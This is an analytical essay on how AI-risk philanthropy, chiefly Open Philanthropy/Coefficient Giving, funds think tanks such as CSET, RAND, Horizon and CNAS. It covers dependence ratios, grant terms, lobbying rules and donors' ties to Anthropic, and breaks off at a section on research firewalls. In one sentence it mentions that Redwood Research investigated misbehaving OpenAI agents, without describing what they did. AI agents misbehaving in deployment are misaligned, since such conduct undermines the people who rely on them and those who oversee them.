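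Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described CSET as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy. This can be checked against CSET's annual report (2023), which lists all donors since 2019 in bands by amount given. Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $100 million. The next band, from $1 million to $6 million, contains the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, and nine donors gave less. Depending on where each gift fell within its band, the other donors gave between $4.8 million and $22.4 million in total, so Open Philanthropy's share of all gifts was between 82 and 95 percent.

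Part of Open Philanthropy's money, however, was meant for 2024 and 2025. If the $101.9 million is spread evenly over the seven years, about $73 million falls before the end of 2023, and the range becomes 76 to 94 percent. Either way, Politico's "almost entirely" is fair or only slightly too strong. The next donors gave far less. For example, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $275,000 for twelve months from October 2024, about 2 percent of Open Philanthropy's yearly average of $14.6 million.

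CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, promised in the same annual report to diversify the centre's funding in 2024. Open Philanthropy is not on the list of 2025 gifts published by CSET (2026). The largest donors on the list were an individual, Craig Falls, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Each gave more than $1 million. Open Philanthropy's absence may reflect timing rather than a quarrel, since the list covers only gifts made in 2025 and the earlier grants were supposed to last through that year. The list also doesn't show whether CSET replaced the money. The gifts add up to at least $2.4 million, but the top band has no upper limit, so the total could be several times that.

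CSET's current donor page is less informative than its old one. The top band in its *Funding Policy* starts at $10 million, and Open Philanthropy is the only donor in it. Readers cannot tell from this page alone whether Open Philanthropy gave $10 million or more than $100 million.

### RAND

Politico and Senator Cruz gave coincidentally similar totals for Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND, but only a $5.5 million AI grant from April appears in both. Politico reported more than $15 million by adding that grant to $10 million for biosecurity in May. In September 2024, Cruz wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that Open Philanthropy had given $16 million the year before for work on AI risks. His total leaves out the biosecurity grant. The footnotes in his letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cite the April grant and another of $10.5 million in October, which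 came too late for Politico's article.

The biosecurity gift also grew. Politico first reported it as $10 million, Open Philanthropy listed it at $14 million by May 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* now lists it at $16.5 million. The gift is still dated May 2023, so someone searching for new gifts in 2024 would miss the increase. The growth probably also explains the four payments in Good Ventures' tax filings that match none of its AI gifts to RAND. The largest is $10 million, the same amount Politico reported, and one more payment of $666,667 would bring their total to $14 million. By the donor's current figures, the gifts dated 2023 total $32.5 million, of which $16 million was for AI.

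| Date of gift | Amount | Use that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund |
| May 2023 | $16.5 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
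| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

RAND received $32 million in gifts for AI work, and gifts for biosecurity bring the total to $48.5 million. If RAND spent the full amount over three years, it spent about $16 million a year, including about $11 million on AI.

Open Philanthropy's gifts are small relative to RAND's total income. Responsible Statecraft's *First of its kind tracker cracks open DC's think tank funding* puts RAND's income from the US government at $1.4 billion over five years, or $280 million a year. Open Philanthropy's gifts equal about 6 percent of that government income, and its AI gifts about 4 percent. Their shares of RAND's total income are lower still because RAND has other income. The gifts and the government income do not cover exactly the same period, but adjusting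 for a year or two would not make Open Philanthropy a dominant funder of RAND.

The unit that works on AI could be in a very different position. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* lists all $6 million of the August 2024 gift as going to that centre. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, an entry in a database of grants, adds $1 million from Jaan Tallinn in 2025. If the centre had no other money, Open Philanthropy supplied 86 percent of its funding. But RAND also has about $21 million for Canary, which covers biosecurity research as well as AI testing, according to RAND's *Canary*. If the centre received all of that, Open Philanthropy's share drops to about a fifth. Government contracts would lower the share further, and the centre's portion of the other discretionary gifts would raise it. A range from a fifth to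 nearly nine-tenths is too wide to support a conclusion. RAND could settle the question by publishing the centre's yearly budget, without naming any donors.

### Horizon and CNAS

Horizon began as Open Philanthropy's own project. An Open Philanthropy grant page lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 class of what was then the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The grant paid for 15 fellows, at about $191,000 each including administrative costs. Open Philanthropy appears to have provided all the funding for that first class.

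Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Politico in 2023 that the organisation now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when the reporter asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, would not say how much it had spent since the first grant, because the number was "in flux". That may have been true, but he could still have answered with a range or the previous year's figure.

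A reader can roughly estimate Good Ventures' share of Horizon's funding without Horizon's help by dividing the $11.84 million on Good Ventures' return by the total revenue on Horizon's Form 990. The reader would need to check whether the payment covered more than one year. Leaving the share unpublished therefore hides less than it seems to, though Horizon loses some of the credit it would earn by volunteering the figure.

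The fellowship also makes it harder to calculate one funder's share of a host's funding. In 2022 the hosts included CSET, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Open Philanthropy paid some of the hosts and some of the fellows directly. When a donor pays an analyst's salary directly, the think tank gains capacity even though no money enters its accounts, so a careful calculation would count the salary as part of the donor's contribution.

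Open Philanthropy's traceable funding of CNAS is modest. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* lists $101,187 over 18 months from September 2021 for a working group on the risks of military AI. That is about $67,000 a year. Large military contractors gave CNAS $6.6 million over five years, about 20 times as much annually. The comparison is incomplete because an Open Philanthropy overview also lists two grants in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher, but gives no amounts. A CNAS spokeswoman told Politico that the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources.

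### The same arithmetic for foreign governments

The Atlantic Council received more money from foreign governments than any other think tank in the Quincy Institute's tracker, with $20.8 million over five years, or $4.2 million a year. Open Philanthropy alone gave CSET more than three times as much in an average year, and it gave RAND nearly four times as much between 2023 and 2025. If scrutiny depended on the size of the funding, AI-risk grants would deserve at least as much as the foreign money that has drawn headlines since 2014.

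But the $20.8 million is the total from all foreign governments. An Atlantic Council scholar who offends one of them risks only that government's contribution, whereas CSET had one donor in its first five years. Calculating a funder's share for the Atlantic Council would also require its total revenue. Some of its programmes may still depend on one government as heavily as the Doha centre presumably did on Qatar.

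### Grant terms, from loose to tight

The share measures how much a donor could take away. The terms show how much the donor has already decided.

| Terms | What the donor settles beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General support | Who receives the money | CSET, 2021 |
| Gift at the chief executive's discretion | Who receives it, and who allocates it | RAND's AI gifts, 2023 to 2025 |
| Programme grant | The topic, and sometimes the study | CNAS working group, 2021 |
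| Grant for a named researcher | The topic and the author | Paul Scharre at CNAS, 2020 |
| Contract for a stated policy result | The change in policy that the work should bring about | Norway and the Center for Global Development, 2013 |

General support can come with some conditions. The August 2021 grant to CSET was "for general support", but Good Ventures added that it was meant particularly for work on security and AI. Tessa Baker, then CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the donor's trust in CSET to pursue the mission written into the grant agreement was "pretty fundamental to our ability to expand the grant". Still, Murdick said the money let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables, which few think tanks can do.

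The two middle rows could be swapped, because a grant for a named researcher can leave him free to choose his questions, while a programme grant can specify a single study, as the Gates money for enrolment policies does. The named grant still looks tighter because the donor can read the researcher's earlier work and knows roughly what it will get, which makes a selection effect likely. Politico noted that Scharre later advocated licensing for advanced AI. He and the donor therefore agree, but it is unclear whether they already agreed before the grant.

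Norway's agreement is at the restrictive end of the range because its documents specified the result, a doubling of American spending on forests abroad. None of the AI-risk grants to CSET, RAND or CNAS specifies a law or a spending figure.

The same donor can give to the same recipient on different terms. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes $103,000 from Good Ventures for one report on marijuana legalisation, already a Good Ventures priority. In 2020 Open Philanthropy funded the work of one RAND researcher, Andrew Lohn. The large gifts without a fixed project began in 2023, when Matheny was RAND's president.

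### What discretion solves and what it moves

When a gift is spent at the chief executive's discretion, the donor's staff do not choose the projects. They do not approve proposals or wait for drafts, and researchers who need money ask their own management instead of a foundation. Matheny seems to have used this freedom, since some of the money that Open Philanthropy files under AI risk went to RAND's graduate school and to a centre for research on China, recipients that a foundation concerned only with AI catastrophe would be unlikely to have chosen. The biosecurity gift, however, looks close to a programme grant in practice, because Open Philanthropy's head of biosecurity recommended it and Matheny designated all of it for biosecurity.

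The arrangement leaves the decision to one person, whom the donor chose with care. Open Philanthropy explained its April 2024 gift by citing Matheny's record at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, at CSET and in the White House. Its 2019 page on CSET described Matheny as largely sharing its aim of doing the most good for the money. A donor who agrees with the person controlling the money has little need to give instructions, so the selection effect that applies to a single scholar also applies to the person who decides how the money is used.

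Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. Such rules are designed to stop outside pressure, but they do much less to limit the influence of a president who shares the donor's priorities, because deciding what RAND should study is part of his job. Even if Open Philanthropy never contacts an analyst, one who wants a share of the $48.5 million has reason to care what Matheny, RAND's president, thinks is important.

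Funding that depends on one person is also fragile. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left in 2021, and Open Philanthropy then gave the centre $38.92 million under Murdick, which is good evidence that CSET's funding did not depend on Matheny alone. RAND's funding has been less secure than CSET's, which began with a five-year commitment. RAND received its AI money in six gifts over about two years, and Open Philanthropy could have decided to stop before each one.

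### The tax rule on lobbying

Tax law largely keeps private foundations from making the most restrictive grants, those earmarked for lobbying. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 percent tax on money that a private foundation spends to influence legislation, and a further 100 percent if the foundation fails to correct it. A grant to a public charity counts as such spending if it is earmarked for lobbying, meaning that the foundation and the charity agree, in writing or orally, to use it that way.

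The charity itself may lobby within limits, and the rule treats the two common kinds of grant differently:

- With general support, the foundation is safe as long as it has not earmarked any of the money for lobbying, even if the charity later spends some of it on lobbying.
- With a grant for a specific project, the foundation can safely give up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. If a project costs $500,000 and plans $50,000 of lobbying, the foundation may give $450,000.

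Lobbying here has a narrow meaning, which generally involves expressing a view on specific legislation to legislators or their staff, or to the public with a call to act. A study that sets out the facts fully and fairly is exempt even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, and so is advice that a congressional committee requests in writing. Trying to influence executive orders or agency rules doesn't count either, because they are not legislation. A foundation can therefore fund a lot of work that it hopes will change policy. Open Philanthropy said publicly that the chance of influencing policy in Vermont was a reason for the marijuana grant.

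The tax rule for private foundations weakens one argument in favour of AI-risk philanthropy, that its grants have looser terms than Norway's agreement. A private foundation could hardly have signed that agreement, because doubling American spending on forests would have required Congress to appropriate the money. Norway's foreign ministry is not a private foundation, so the tax did not apply to it. Loose terms may reflect a donor's restraint or its lawyers' advice, and the grant pages cannot show which. Gifts that the recipient can spend at its own discretion are better evidence of restraint than the absence of a legislative target, because the law would have allowed Good Ventures to specify every research project at RAND.

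### Whether more donors would help

The usual way to reduce dependence on one donor is to add others, and the effective number of donors shows whether this has worked. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the budget. Four donors who each give a quarter of the budget have an effective number of 1 ÷ (4 × 0.25²) = 4. CSET had 13 listed donors at the end of 2023, but its effective number was between 1.1 and 1.5.

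The formula assumes donors decide separately. Suppose three of the four equal donors follow the same adviser. If that adviser loses faith in the think tank, it loses three-quarters of its budget at once. Counting those three donors as one reduces the effective number from 4 to 1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6. Advice is rarely binding, so the real figure is between 1.6 and 4.

AI-risk donors share advice. In *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Founders Pledge recommended CSET to its donors, mainly because of Matheny's abilities. It acknowledged that new organisations are risky to fund, but gave Open Philanthropy's recommendation as among the reasons it was less concerned. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. A donor who followed this advice would have added a name to CSET's list of funders without adding a fully independent judgement.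 Open Philanthropy has also funded such advice directly, giving the Effective Institutions Project $400,000 over two years for work that included advising philanthropists on AI governance.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving called for more funders to enter AI safety. This counts in its favour, because a donor that wanted to keep grantees dependent would have little reason to invite other funders. New donors would make grantees more independent if they hired their own staff to evaluate grants. If they gave through Coefficient Giving instead, they would mostly add to the money that its staff already decide how to spend.

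Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan expects the next wave of funding to depend on AI companies' stock-market listings. Donors whose wealth comes from the same few companies could all lose the means to give in the same bad year, even if they hire different advisers.

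CSET's recent donors look more independent of one another. Google.org, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, share no obvious adviser with Open Philanthropy. But the 2025 list also includes Apple and Nvidia, and the cumulative list includes Microsoft and the AI data company Scale AI. CSET has reduced its reliance on one foundation partly by accepting money from companies whose business its research covers.

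### The claim about the political right

Some people in the AI safety field believe that dependence on Open Philanthropy has a partisan effect. They claim that it would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz is active in Democratic politics and does not want to be associated with such work. If so, organisations that depend on its money would avoid working with conservatives without being told to.

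Horizon places fellows with both parties. In 2023 its fellows worked for the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that a grantee loses its funding if it has any contact with the right. Those who make the claim answer that the donor tolerates bipartisan work, but that a grantee would endanger its grant if it became publicly associated with Republicans rather than Democrats.

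This narrower version is plausible but poorly supported. Its proponents rely largely on what they have heard privately, and they name no group that lost a grant for this reason. The balance in Horizon's placements would not settle the question either, since a cautious grantee would keep the same balance. Better evidence would come from comparing Open Philanthropy's grants to openly conservative and openly progressive policy groups that do similar work on AI, or from a grantee willing to describe a project it dropped. Even if the claim is true, it matters more for grantees with a higher dependence ratio. RAND as a whole could absorb the loss of a donor whose giving equals about 6 percent of its government income, while CSET in 2022 would have had to take even a rumour about that donor's politics seriously.

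## How to tell whether the donor stands to gain

CSET depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money between 2019 and 2025. How much that should worry a reader depends partly on what Open Philanthropy and the couple who funded it hoped to gain from AI policy. Critics say they stood to profit. Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, a leading AI company, and people at Open Philanthropy had close ties to both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Some of the scholars Open Philanthropy funded were asking Congress for rules that might have helped those companies.

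### Profit, power and belief

A donor may back a policy because it would make the donor richer, because it would give influence to people the donor trusts, or because the donor believes in the cause. The older cases include all three motives. Lennar and FedEx hoped to make money, and Qatar wanted better standing in Washington. Peter Lewis thought marijuana should be legal, and Norway apparently wanted to reduce deforestation.

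Conflict rules deal mostly with profit. An American federal official commits a crime if she knowingly works on a matter that affects her own finances or those of her spouse, her minor children or any organisation she serves as a director or employee. FARA deals only with foreign influence. No comparable rule covers a donor motivated only by belief in a cause, and it is hard to see how one could, since charities exist to serve causes.

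Tim Stretton, who follows Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, would go further. He told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. That rule would cover funders motivated by belief as well as those who stand to profit. But if applied to think tanks, it would rule out most foundation grants, because most foundations only fund research on subjects they care about.

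In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, AI-risk funders and grantees defended themselves almost entirely by denying financial motives or interests. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was misguided to think that the grantmaker, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He added that Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants and sat on Anthropic's board, "holds no financial interest" in the company. RAND's spokesman called Matheny, who helped oversee Anthropic, a "financially disinterested trustee".

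Even if all of this is true, a reader who asks only about money will miss other ties. A director without shares still has a say in how a company is run and owes it a duty of loyalty. Moskovitz explained his investment partly in terms of influence, saying that strategic investments "can elevate attention" to safety and security.

### Who had ties to which company, and until when

| Tie | Began | Ended |
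|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 2017 | A single award of $30 million |
| Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board | 2017 | 2021 |
| Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic | 2021 | Continues, at least partly through a nonprofit |
| FTX's shares in Anthropic | By 2022 | 2024 |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president | Before 2023 | Continues |
| Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board | By October 2023 | 2024 |
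| Matheny on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | By February 2025 | Continues |

The ties to OpenAI are older. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million. Levine stressed that the grant supported safety work and bought no shares. But it coincided with a seat on OpenAI's board, which shares might not have secured. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, held the seat from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). In 2023 Asana and OpenAI still shared a director, Adam D'Angelo.

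Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, an AI-risk donor whose gifts RAND also lists, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Schmidt is one of the donors who made CSET less dependent on Open Philanthropy, and if he kept his shares, he has the same kind of interest in Anthropic as Moskovitz had. FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also paid for work on AI risk, put $500 million into Anthropic. It no longer has a stake, which sold for $884 million in 2024, with the proceeds going to FTX's customers.

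Several of the ties overlapped in the autumn of 2023. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board that October, when he recommended the $10.5 million gift to RAND. Matheny, RAND's president, decided how RAND would spend it. That September, he had become one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing. It is worth knowing that an Anthropic director recommended money for a policy institute whose president helped oversee Anthropic, whether or not either man owned shares in the company.

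RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts. He still gave it up in December 2023, after about three months. Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work. This was a stricter test than the one RAND's spokesman had used in October, when having no money at stake seemed to be enough. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024.

Karnofsky's marriage is harder to dismiss as a financial interest than either of those seats. In 2023 he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and had previously been its chief executive. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and co-founder. Under the rule for federal officials, her shares would count as his. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At $83 a share, the price Anthropic (2026) set for its listing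 in November, they would be worth about $20 billion.

Her stake was worth far less in 2023, and she has promised to give most of it away. Nobody has shown that Karnofsky steered a think-tank grant to help Anthropic. But Levine's denial was about motives, and a conflict of interest exists regardless of motive. The proper response would have been to keep Karnofsky out of decisions about grants that might affect Anthropic, and to disclose his recusal publicly. He had left Open Philanthropy by the time Anthropic hired him, so his household's shares no longer conflicted with his work as a grantmaker.

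### What became of the Anthropic shares

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Outsiders couldn't hold him to this, since he still owned the shares. In 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, he and Tuna moved $500 million of those shares into a nonprofit vehicle. This commitment is much firmer, because a charity can't hand its assets back to the donor.

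A claim that circulated in 2026 put the shares at more than $7 billion. Tax filings can't confirm it yet, because the newest Good Ventures return on ProPublica predates the transfer. Two similar figures could be mistaken for support, but neither measures the Anthropic stake. The return shows total assets of $7.94 billion, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion since it began.

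A later tax return may settle the matter. Private foundations must publish the names of their large contributors and the market value of their assets, so the transfer should appear if the shares went to Good Ventures or another private foundation. If they went to another kind of nonprofit, they may never appear in a public filing.

In the meantime the value can be estimated:

*value now = value at transfer × (company's value now ÷ company's value at transfer) × fraction left after dilution*

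When a company issues new shares, each existing holder's percentage shrinks, which is called dilution. Anthropic issued many shares between 2025 and its listing, so we can suppose that the block lost a quarter of its percentage. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November. We still don't know the price at which the $500 million was measured, which matters because Anthropic's value rose almost sixfold during 2025.

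| Company's value at transfer | Block now, before dilution | Block now, after dilution |
|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $14.2 billion | $10.7 billion |
| $183 billion (September 2025) | $4.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| About $350 billion (November 2025) | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

The claim therefore holds only if the $500 million reflects a price from early 2025, which it may well do. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). At that valuation, shares worth $500 million in March 2025 would have been worth about $7.8 billion, ignoring dilution, which is close to the claimed figure. But Longterm Wiki dates the transfer to November 2025, and if the shares were worth $500 million at November's price, they would be worth only about $2 billion today. Either the date is wrong, the $500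 million was an older valuation, or the claim is too high.

How much Moskovitz kept is also unclear. The wiki describes the $500 million as a portion of his stake and puts the whole, as a guess, at 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the company, which would now be worth between $14 billion and $44 billion. The guess deserves little weight because it relies on a valuation of $595 billion in March 2026, only weeks after Anthropic closed a funding round at $380 billion. At the March 2025 price, $500 million was 0.8 percent of Anthropic, so if the low guess is right, he may have kept nothing. Only the 2023 promise covers anything he did keep.

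Moskovitz can no longer profit privately from the shares that moved, because he cannot spend the gains on himself or leave them to his heirs. But his grant budget still grows with Anthropic. If the vehicle is Good Ventures and its other assets have stayed at $7.9 billion, Anthropic would make up between a fifth and well over half of the foundation's wealth. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5 percent of its investments each year. On the high estimate, a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cut that yearly minimum by about $53 million, nearly as much as the five-year grant that launched CSET.

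Many foundations hold shares in the company that made their founder rich. This one's money came from Facebook, whose parent, Meta, also builds advanced AI. Critics of the Anthropic stake seldom mention this possible interest. In May 2025, Bloomberg stopped counting Moskovitz's Meta shares because it could no longer confirm how many he held, and its estimate of his wealth fell by about $18 billion. Any test of whether his grants protect his portfolio should also consider how the policies they support would affect Meta.

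### Whether licensing would have helped Anthropic

The charge of profit was sharpest over the proposal that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included this requirement in a framework they published in 2023. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Jeff Alstott, one of his researchers at RAND, had sent a licensing plan to about 40 congressional staff in the spring, and Paul Scharre of CNAS also argued for licensing. All three worked at institutions that received money from Open Philanthropy.

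Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies would be able to cope with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine argued instead that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on the companies that already have vast resources. He wrote that this would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and would not need a licence.

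Levine and Raji are comparing different companies. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in testing, security and lawyers, whatever the size of the firm. A leading company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice. A start-up whose models fall below the threshold would pay nothing and gain a little on the leader, as Levine expects. But Raji is worried about a challenger that has $200 million a year and is trying to build a model good enough to compete with the leader's. It would lose a tenth of its budget.

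Levine is right about the market as a whole only if the threshold stays above what small companies build, even as their models improve, and the exempt models are good enough to compete with the licensed ones. Raji's argument depends on there being challengers that a licence would stop. If chips and electricity for a leading model cost billions, a $20 million licence changes very little, because small firms are already shut out. Her case is stronger if the licence also brings delay and official discretion, because large companies can wait for a decision and get to know the officials who make it.

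Congress has not enacted the framework, so nobody has seen which of them was right, but the companies' positions are some evidence. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, and Open Philanthropy held no shares in his company, OpenAI. Moskovitz did hold shares in Anthropic, but one of its founders, Jack Clark, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". This counts against a simple profit motive, though not decisively, because Clark's remark was only a tweet and a company can gain from a rule that its founders dislike.

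Licensing is a poor test of motives, because someone who feared an AI catastrophe would favour it whether or not he owned shares. A better test is a policy that he might support out of fear of catastrophe but that would hurt him financially if he owned shares. The clearest example is a halt to the training of more powerful models, which would cost Anthropic a great deal. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The refusal is consistent with her explanation, but equally consistent with a judgement that public campaigns for a pause would fail or do harm, which many people with no shares in Anthropic also believe.

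Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research doesn't settle whether a grantee can criticize Anthropic without losing its funding, because Redwood investigated agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Better evidence would be a grantee that published something damaging about Anthropic and then had its grant renewed.

The alliance between the company and its early backers may also be weaker than the ties of 2023 suggest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it. In an interview with Smith, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered a question about his organisation's reputation with "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But the interview also calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives, who are about to have a lot more to give.

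### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Moskovitz's shares, whatever their exact value, are worth far less than what Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, and the value of that pledge has roughly tripled since the winter, along with the company's.

| Date | Company's value | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $38 billion |
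| October 2026, at the last private price | $965 billion | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November 2026, at the listing price | About $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |
| 19 November 2026, after a day's trading | $1.75 trillion | About $130 billion |

The October figure comes from Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and the $112 billion from ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Seven stakes of 240 million shares each, at $83 a share, are worth $139 billion, and 80 percent of that is just under $112 billion. The last row scales the pledge up in proportion to the company's value.

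None of this is binding. Dina (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* that Anthropic describes the pledge as "voluntary, revocable" in its filing. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give modestly or not at all in the early years, though he expects this group to follow through eventually.

Money will also come through the company in two other ways. It plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), it also matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees at up to three to one. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring, so little of their money has reached anyone yet.

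Berger thinks that AI fortunes, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He used an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets, made by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of it each year. Most of the money may go to global health, animal welfare or causes nobody has predicted, but even a tiny fraction would transform AI policy research. If the founders spent a tenth of their $112 billion each year and gave 1 percent of that to think tanks, the think tanks would get $112 million annually, more than seven times what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in an average year.

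These donors would have a more direct interest in AI policy than Moskovitz had. Many of them still work at Anthropic, and most will keep some shares. An anonymous commenter quoted by Transformer expects them to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities whose work suits the company. They could do so sincerely, since someone who joined Anthropic because she thinks it makes AI safer will naturally admire research that reaches the same conclusion.

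Giving shares away does not always mean giving up the voting power that comes with them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the documents filed for the listing include two irrevocable agreements under which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of charitable holders. The charities can still receive the money from those shares. The agreements add little in practice, because a company the founders jointly own already has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

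Anthropic also pays for research directly, as JPMorgan Chase and Lennar did. In June 2026 it announced $200 million to support workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). One critic responded that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving it to the companies. The gift raises an ordinary corporate conflict of interest, and the rules Brookings adopted after 2016 would apply to it unchanged.

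### Who refuses the money

Organisations that inspect AI companies have the most to lose from such gifts. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. The new version recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that many employees are part of the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

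The policies that Transformer collected differ a good deal:

- METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, takes no money from AI companies, from their executives or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says that it has usually been stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations.
- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, does accept money from large AI companies.
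- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses corporate contributions from developers of the most advanced AI and, at present, personal donations from their employees.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, all nonprofits that work on AI risk, had published no policy on gifts from these companies' staff.

Tarbell's rule is the strictest of these as written, since METR's permits donations from an ordinary engineer who has no dealings with METR. Epoch's choice is not necessarily worse for readers, because they can take a company's payment into account when Epoch discloses it.

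None of the stated rules clearly covers money given through an intermediary. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, and has taken money from Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to AI-risk donors. Transformer disclosed both facts in its article. If Anthropic employees give to a Coefficient Giving fund that then supports Tarbell, they will have paid for journalism about their employer without breaking Tarbell's rule. Some of them will give through donor-advised funds, so the next wave of AI-risk money will be harder to trace than Good Ventures' grants.

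Matching gifts raise a further problem because Anthropic pays the match in its own non-voting stock. A nonprofit that kept the shares would have a clear financial interest in Anthropic and, under Anthropic's own policy, could not review the company. Selling the shares at once would remove that interest, but the nonprofit would still depend on donors whose next gift is larger when Anthropic does well.

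Donors and recipients both have an incentive to protect Anthropic's share price, but the donors' incentive is stronger. If an evaluator published a finding that cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, the founders' pledge would shrink by about $13 billion. The evaluator would lose very little from the fall itself, because it would have received only a small fraction of that money. Its larger risk is that annoyed donors would give to someone else. A think tank or an evaluator can protect itself against that risk by refusing gifts from employees of the companies it studies, including gifts made through a fund, or by capping them at a share of its budget that it could do without.

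## How to check the rules that keep donors out of research

Few think tanks could survive without money from donors who have a stake in their subject. Most accept some and rely on a firewall, or set of rules, to limit those donors' influence. RAND, CSET, CNAS and Brookings all claim to protect their research this way, so the claim alone doesn't help a reader choose between them. A reader can learn more by asking which decisions the rules cover and who makes each one.

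### The parts of a firewall

Someone must first decide whether to accept a gift. If the fundraiser who sought the gift also approves it, nobody involved has much reason to refuse it. Someone then chooses the research question, and a donor who controls that choice can influence the research without interfering in the scholars' later work.

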